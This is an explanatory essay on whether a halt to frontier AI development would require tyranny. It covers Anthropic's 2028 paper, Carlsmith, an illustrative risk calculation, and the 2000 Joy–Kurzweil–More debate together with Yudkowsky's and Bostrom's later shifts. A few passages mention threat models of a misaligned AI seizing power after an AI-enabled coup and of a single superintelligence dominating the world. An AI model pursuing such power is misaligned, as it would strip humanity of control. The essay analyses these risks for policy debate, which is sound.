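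### If only some countries stop

Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026) explains why a pause by the United States and its allies, but not China, could be worse than a race. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and AI could remove that need. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Better AI would make this repression cheaper and more thorough, and China exports the technology to other autocrats.

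Anthropic wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI by 2028. In May it estimated the American lead at several months or more. It proposes extending the lead mainly by keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies and preventing them from training their models on the answers of American ones. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. However, American export law covers the sale of chips and not their use from abroad, so Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

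In the paper's worse scenario for 2028, American officials leave such gaps open, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China deploys them in its army and economy faster than democracies deploy theirs. Anthropic would benefit commercially from rules that held back Chinese competitors, so its confidence in those rules deserves some caution. But its warning about repression is hard to dismiss, and people without that commercial interest share it.

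Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee, agrees that democracies could lose ground. They might regulate their own companies while authoritarian governments did not, give rivals time to catch up, or have to share technical secrets with an international body. He thinks discussions of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this risk. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty.

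This objection is strong against a halt in democracies alone but much weaker against one that China also keeps. If the United States and China both really stop, the Chinese government does not get better AI by waiting, though the United States loses a lead it could have used. But China might cheat, and a dictatorship can probably hide a project more easily than a country with a free press and independent courts, so the same treaty might restrain the United States more than China.

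A lead can also make a short halt easier. Amodei suggested in January that democracies deny chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. A country that was 18 months ahead could stop for a year without anyone's consent and still be six months ahead. He thought this could give democracies a few extra years at most, because China would eventually make enough chips of its own.

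Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States is well ahead. That seems doubtful, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage its rival's data centers instead of negotiating, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

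A large American lead would bring its own danger of tyranny. In Anthropic's better scenario, the few companies that lead the world are all American. That would make it harder for China to dominate other countries, but it would also help create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A president or chief executive who controlled these companies' systems would have little to fear from foreign rivals. Amodei's essay discusses this danger more fully than the company's paper. He worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army and suggests that other branches of government may need to oversee its use directly.

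### How fear of a rival encourages racing

Fear of a rival's rule can also decide whether a treaty is possible. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country need not race if its rival goes slowly, contrary to the common assumption that each country has to race whatever the others do. If your country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of a world order that your country leads. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If both go slowly, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the two.

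A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, but if it expects the rival to hold back, it may do better by holding back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Each side would then need reassurance more than threats, so a treaty could work with less coercion than critics expect.

Whether the example works out this way depends on how bad each side thinks the other's rule would be. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and going slowly leads to something halfway between your rule and your rival's. If your rival's rule is worth 0.5, going slowly together scores 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and rushing alone scores 0.5. But if you think your rival's rule would be as bad as extinction, going slowly together scores 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 for rushing alone.

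Suppose a government considers its rival's supremacy as bad as extinction, and values shared influence halfway between that and its own supremacy. It would accept a 50 percent chance of killing everyone to avoid sharing influence. The halfway assumption matters a good deal, because a slowdown might leave both countries free to run their own affairs, which most people would value far more highly. Still, anyone who tells voters that Chinese or American supremacy would be as bad as extinction makes a race harder to stop.

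### If every country stops

A worldwide halt wouldn't give a rival the lead, but it might concentrate control of AI. Of the ways restraint could do more harm than good, this one worries Carlsmith most. He is less concerned about national regulation. The American agency that certifies aircraft doesn't build or own them, or limit their manufacture to one company. A national AI regulator could likewise decide which models were safe without controlling any of them.

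Countries that distrust one another have no neutral regulator to turn to. They could solve this by sharing their secrets and merging their research into one international project. Alternatively, one country or alliance could use AI to become strong enough militarily to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, whoever decided whether AI could be developed further would also own the most advanced AI.

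The simplest kind of halt avoids most of this. If nobody may train a more powerful model, an international project has no such model to control, and inspectors who can only switch machines off have much less power to abuse. But Carlsmith, who doubts that such a halt could last for decades, would want researchers to use the time to study advanced AI systems, partly with AI's help. This would make a halt more useful but could give some researchers and officials access to AI that the public doesn't have.

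Carlsmith is also wary of the surveillance governments would need to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI algorithms. He calls it "extremely scary in itself", even with AI tools to protect privacy, and finds it much more frightening than anything needed to control chips. So the most dangerous design would be a long halt that policed research everywhere and kept the best AI for a single project.

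He also gives the opposing argument, that unrestrained development could concentrate power in a company or a government too, and that a delay would give legislatures and courts time to prepare. Even a government that didn't worry about losing control of AI might join a halt to prevent a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy.

But extra time may help less with preventing tyranny than with safety research. Researchers rarely know less after a year's work, but Carlsmith points out that power could easily become more concentrated during a pause. He adds that it may be harder to say when a society is ready for advanced AI. A government could use a ten-year halt to pass laws against AI-enabled repression, or it could use the time to buy more cameras and drones.

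### An illustrative comparison

The following figures are invented, but they help to show what people disagree about. Suppose that without a halt there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of lasting tyranny. With a halt the chances are 4 percent and 14 percent. Let w be how bad tyranny is compared with extinction, so that w = 0.5 means half as bad. The expected harm is 10 + 10w without a halt and 4 + 14w with one, so the halt is better when

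10 + 10w > 4 + 14w, or w < 1.5

The limit on w is the reduction in the risk of extinction divided by the increase in the risk of tyranny, both in percentage points. Someone who thinks tyranny is as bad as extinction would favour this halt, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad would oppose it. If the halt cut the risk of extinction only from 2 percent to 1 percent and still raised the risk of tyranny by four points, w would have to be below 0.25 to justify it.

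| Assumption | Extinction risk | Tyranny risk | Halt is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a large danger | 10% to 4% | 10% to 14% | w is below 1.5 |
| Extinction is a small danger | 2% to 1% | 10% to 14% | w is below 0.25 |
| Belrose's figures, read as favourably to a halt as possible | 2% to 0% | Up by 30 points | w is below about 0.07 |
| A halt also makes tyranny less likely, as Scher and colleagues believe | 2% to 1% | 10% to 8% | Always |
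| A rival ignores the halt and takes the lead | 10% to 10% | 10% to 14% | Never |

Many people who seem to disagree about the value of freedom may instead disagree about the danger of AI. The figures in the first row imply that everyone whose w is below 1.5 should support the halt, including people who think permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, while Belrose's figures imply that almost nobody should. As long as tyranny counts as bad, the results in the last two rows depend on the factual question of whether a halt would make tyranny more or less likely, whatever the value of w. Scher and colleagues and Anthropic disagree about that question, partly because they have different kinds of halt in mind.

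Moral views matter much more in the second row. Someone who cares chiefly about humanity's long future might set w near 1, because a permanent tyranny could waste that future almost as completely as extinction. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today might set it much lower, since most people who live under dictators would rather be alive than dead. Someone who expects endless cruelty could reasonably set it above 1.

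Using a single w also gives a tyranny that lasts fifty years the same weight as one that lasts forever. Suppose that, of the 14 points of tyranny risk with a halt, 8 come from people who use AI to seize power after the halt ends, and 6 come from governments that abuse the halt's own powers. Suppose also that the first kind of tyranny would be permanent and as bad as extinction. Then, even in the second row, the halt would be better as long as a police state that grew out of the inspections was less than half as bad as extinction, perhaps because people could eventually overthrow it. Critics can reply that such a state would still have today's AI for surveillance, and so might last much longer than earlier ones did.

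Part of the increase in the risk of tyranny comes from humanity surviving in more futures, not from the halt's powers. In the first row, 90 percent of futures without a halt avoid extinction, and one in nine of those is a tyranny. If a halt prevented extinction in another 6 percent of futures and the same proportion of surviving futures were tyrannies, the risk of tyranny would rise from 10 percent to about 10.7 percent. Better safeguards might remove the other 3.3 points of the increase.

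The calculation can't show which row describes the real world. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or a worldwide halt, so the probabilities are judgements, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. The calculation also leaves out war, the benefits of AI that a halt would delay, and the chance that a treaty would fail.

Extinction and tyranny are separate risks, but they affect each other. A commenter on the online summary of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself, so measures against coups might also reduce the risk of extinction. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of losing control of it but gives a would-be dictator a more reliable tool.

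The designers of a halt can change some of these numbers. If judges, expiry dates and narrow powers held the increase in the risk of tyranny to one point instead of four, the limit in the second row would rise from 0.25 to 1. People who think tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and who expect a halt to reduce extinction risk by only one point, would then have reason to support it.

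## The objection of 2000 compared with today's

The charge that stopping a technology would require tyranny is older than the proposals to pause AI. Technologists made it in reply to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay published in Wired in 2000. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted the world to stop developing some of the technologies his own industry was helping to create. Some of the same people have taken part in both debates, but the technologies differ in the facilities they need. Joy feared things that people could make in a small laboratory, while frontier AI has so far needed some of the largest industrial sites on Earth.

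### What Joy wanted to give up

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. All three might produce something that copies itself, such as an engineered germ or a microscopic robot. He wrote that a nuclear weapon had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, but that "knowledge alone" would be enough for the new dangers.

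He considered defensive shields and rejected them, partly because a shield against runaway nanomachines might itself attack living things. That left relinquishment, his word for giving up a dangerous line of technology. He wrote that this would mean "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he did not list the kinds.

Joy thought governments could verify relinquishment, though with difficulty. They would extend the methods used for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", checking computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to "this loss of privacy and freedom of action", so he conceded much of the Monitoring premise before anyone raised it.

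The 1972 convention banning biological weapons was a poor model. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its germ-weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because they might expose companies' secrets. Joy also praised the earlier American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, but the Soviet government did not do the same.

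### The replies of Kurzweil and More

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought them impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that a government has no single nanotechnology programme to close, because the technology comes from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry and many unconnected projects pursue it. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on "deadly expertise".

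Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree, for example, not to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Under one design he liked, such a machine would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, much as some proposed AI chips would need a regularly renewed licence. He also wanted oversight by regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance" by the police, and noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out words in telephone calls.

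The word "totalitarian" does not appear in that article. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quoted Kurzweil as saying that the technologies "cannot be stopped". He made the charge explicitly in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop them, and that even this would probably fail because work would continue underground. In 2000 he himself asked for more surveillance, though of a limited kind.

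Max More was much more hostile. He was a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, a centre of transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. In the institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), More called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised both cures and military power. He argued that a country that gave them up alone would be disarming itself, and he wanted open societies to develop them faster to defend themselves against less careful developers.

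More also called relinquishment "ethically appalling" because it would prolong disease and ageing, which he described as a "serial extinction" of humanity. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice.

He raised authoritarian control only in a parenthesis, as a third reason to reject relinquishment that he would leave for a separate response, which he does not appear to have published. The press release accompanying the essay, More's *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), opened with survival and ethics. The essay says that coercive enforcement would turn Joy's "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", and it lists book burning and state control of science among the historical means of suppressing knowledge. But it devotes far more space to why relinquishment would fail than to what enforcing it would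 be like.

### The five premises in 2000 and now

Joy and his critics all accepted Reach. Joy hoped that people could agree "as a species" on what to give up, and More answered that they wouldn't. Today's advocates also accept Reach, at least for a long halt, but a halt on frontier training could start with just the United States, China and the few countries that supply advanced chips. Joy couldn't have started with so few, because almost any country with a good biology department might have had to be included.

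On Force, the critics of 2000 had to assume the coercion themselves, since Joy named no penalty and nobody to impose one. He admired an American report of 1946 that proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international agency, and he quoted the historian Richard Rhodes's view that it would have prevented a secret arms race without an "armed world government". Rhodes also thought that Bernard Baruch, who presented the resulting plan to the United Nations, had doomed it by adding sanctions, although Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. Enforcement provisions can therefore lead states to reject a plan that needs their consent. Joy's essay is closest today to the Statement on Superintelligence, which doesn't name an enforcer either. Critics of the 2025 draft treaty have a stronger case than More had, because its text includes sabotage and bombing.

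Monitoring has changed the most. Joy observed that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes more like permitted work. He thought verification had been easier in 1945, when governments could mostly separate military from commercial nuclear research and instruments could detect radioactivity. AI shares part of that advantage. Inspectors can count chips about as objectively as they can measure radiation, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Joy described this difficulty, and engineers are now trying to solve it with network taps and repeated calculations.

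The debate in 2000 hardly touched on permanence. Joy gave no date or condition for resuming the abandoned research. He thought that dangerous ideas could never be "put back in a box", and hoped the world would make a habit of relinquishment. Because he did not promise that the halt would end, his critics had no reason to warn that a temporary measure might become permanent, as Matthew Barnett did in 2023.

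The Comparison premise was also different. Kurzweil and More mostly weighed relinquishment against the cures, wealth and knowledge that would be lost. Nora Belrose instead weighs the risk of permanent tyranny against the risk of extinction, and her argument depends on a very low estimate of the danger from AI. Kurzweil's argument did not need a low estimate of danger. Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", but he still opposed broad relinquishment because he expected it to leave the technology with worse people. To answer him, an advocate of a halt would have to show that the halt would hold, not just that the danger is large.

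### Whether cheaper training brings Joy's problem back

Joy predicted that by 2030 manufacturers would build, "in quantity", computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for machines as intelligent as people. A desktop computer in 2000 performed around a billion operations a second, and a million times that is 10¹⁵, roughly the top speed of one H100. Joy's hardware forecast was about right and, if anything, too cautious about the date. But developers now train a frontier model on 100,000 such chips rather than one, so a halt can begin with targeted inspection.

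Falling compute needs are closing the gap. Training a model like Grok 4 in a year on a single H100 would require methods about 40,000 times as efficient. Developers would reach that efficiency in nearly ten years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in less than five if it fell tenfold.

Even then, AI would differ somewhat from Joy's germs, because it would still require an advanced chip, which few factories make, whereas anyone with one live sample of a bacterium can grow more in warm broth. Governments might therefore keep some control by watching chip sales, though they would have a great many buyers to watch.

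Two other parts of AI already fit Joy's description. One is the discovery of better training methods, which may need only a good idea and some small experiments. The draft treaty's ban on teaching or publishing certain research is relinquishment in almost exactly Joy's sense, and More's remark about book burning is a serious objection to that ban, though it hardly applies to a register of data centers. The other part is finished models, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Joy objected to waiting because information, unlike uranium, needs no mining or refining, and his objection applies to weights as well as to ideas.

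In 2000, Kurzweil took comfort from how little harm computer viruses had done. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers, and credited defences that had developed alongside the attacks. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has studied catastrophic risks for decades, also discussed viruses at an online panel in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, Sandberg said that nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers can handle viruses without it. He put AI somewhere in between, and warned that it is getting smaller and harder to monitor, unlike nuclear weapons, which need huge enrichment plants.

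### Kurzweil and More since 2023

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter of March 2023. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, called the letter's criterion, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", too vague to be practical. He also warned that those who paused might fall far behind "corporations or nations" that did not, and thought there was a "more tailored way" to address the signers' concerns. This is recognisably his argument for fine-grained relinquishment. He did not claim that the pause would need a totalitarian state, which was reasonable because the signers had asked for only six months, whereas his earlier objection was to abandoning whole sciences.

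In 2023, Max More published an essay against what he saw as excessive fear of AI. The British futurist David Wood replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that More had left out responsible development, an option between stopping and rushing. Wood accepted that people should learn by trial and error when mistakes do local harm, but not when one mistake could ruin everyone. More answered in a comment that he did want precautions, and that he would hold the makers and users of AI to account through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, which he expected the industry to capture, and gave American nuclear regulation as an example of the harm such agencies do.

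A footnote in Joy's essay had already raised a problem with liability. It cites David Forrest's argument that no developer of nanotechnology could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop it. Since no company can lose more than it owns, liability for the largest dangers would either amount to a ban or barely deter anyone. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

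On the same panel as Sandberg, More mainly argued that blocking advanced AI would cause deaths, because the technology might cure ageing. By Stellar Moments' account, he also raised the authoritarian argument he had put off in 2000, saying that actually preventing AI would take a "global authoritarian regime" with so much control from above that it would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also on the panel, described a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb North Korea's data centers with conventional weapons if North Korea broke it. The two men were partly addressing different complaints, since More's was about liberty everywhere and Yudkowsky's example involves war and one state's sovereignty.

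More is the clearest link between the two debates, since he raised the objection in 2000 and was still making it in 2026. The Foresight Institute is another link. Kurzweil had recommended its guidelines for safe nanotechnology to Joy, and Mark Miller, a senior fellow there, debated Yudkowsky on superintelligence. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Miller argued that a pause would make it more likely for a single superintelligence to dominate the world, which he considers the greatest danger. He too fears concentrated power, but in the hands of an AI that emerges after the pause rather than the government that enforces it.

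Most recent critics have no such traceable link. Belrose, Barnett and Hanson do not appear to cite Joy, Kurzweil or More when they make the charge. Haldar writes that a moratorium would put companies and citizens under an "all-seeing police state", because someone would have to look into every data center. This closely resembles More's "dystopia", but there is no sign that Haldar took it from him. Some critics must have known the earlier argument, since Hanson wrote for the Extropy Institute's magazine in the 1990s and Peter Thiel helped Kurzweil and Yudkowsky start a conference on superintelligence in 2006. But anyone who asks how a government would enforce a worldwide ban can reach the objection independently.

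### How Yudkowsky and Bostrom moved

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes Yudkowsky, More and Sandberg as influential members of the Extropians mailing list around 2000. Joy was not popular there. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a subscriber predicted that many on the list would disagree with Joy because he thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Some transhumanists would also count people turning themselves into something better as an end of humanity, and would welcome it.

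Yudkowsky was then trying to bring about superintelligence. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but his remedies were "unworkable". Two months later another member, Eugene Leitl, took Joy's side and asked AI researchers to "hold the horses until we're ready". In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that this was too much to ask unless Leitl could explain in detail why slowing down would reduce the risk.

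He gave an example with numbers. Suppose that going ahead carries a 20 percent risk of destroying humanity. Relinquishment has a 1 percent chance of removing the risk altogether, but a 99 percent chance of failing and leaving a risk of 60 percent, because rogue groups would build the technology in secret. Anyone who chose relinquishment would then face a total risk of

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

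which is about three times the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought Joy preferred this bad gamble because he could not bear to accept any risk of extinction at all.

Yudkowsky was just as sceptical of milder rules. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who favoured regulation, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) records a challenge that Yudkowsky used to put to people who favoured regulation, which was to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Yudkowsky says there that nobody has ever managed it. In 2025 researchers at the institute he co-founded published fifteen articles of such regulations.

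By 2023 he was writing in TIME that even a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium". He could have reached this conclusion without giving up his 2001 reasoning. If going ahead carries a 95 percent risk rather than a 20 percent one, a gamble with a 59.4 percent risk is the better choice. At that level of risk, a failed ban also can't make things much worse. At the panel he said he differed from the others in his factual predictions rather than his values, and Stellar Moments reports that he had grown more pessimistic from watching how people handled AI systems they didn't understand.

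Yudkowsky's old objection may also help explain why his later plan is so severe. In 2001 he thought relinquishment would fail because rogue groups would carry on in secret. Someone who still believes that, but now thinks a halt is essential, needs a way to stop the rogue groups, and Yudkowsky's is to destroy their data centers. That is possible only because the data centers are large enough to find, and it would have been nearly useless against the small laboratories that Joy feared.

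Nick Bostrom's position changed less. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in the message to Leitl, Yudkowsky asks "Nick" whether his paper on existential risks is out yet. In that paper, published in 2002, Bostrom wrote that governments probably could not prevent anyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least while surveillance was limited and the technology needed no rare materials or large plants. He also thought a group of states might sometimes have to act against another country before it did something catastrophic. He therefore already recognized that a strict ban might need both surveillance and force. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which came between the two debates, he asked whether such powers might be worth having. He has not campaigned for a halt as Yudkowsky has, and his 2026 paper on timing lists many ways a pause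 could go wrong.

Bostrom's condition about rare materials and large plants shows how the two debates differ more clearly than anything Joy's critics wrote in 2000. Frontier AI training needs both, so Bostrom's argument that a ban would be nearly impossible does not yet apply. It would begin to apply if people could train the same models on a few ordinary computers.
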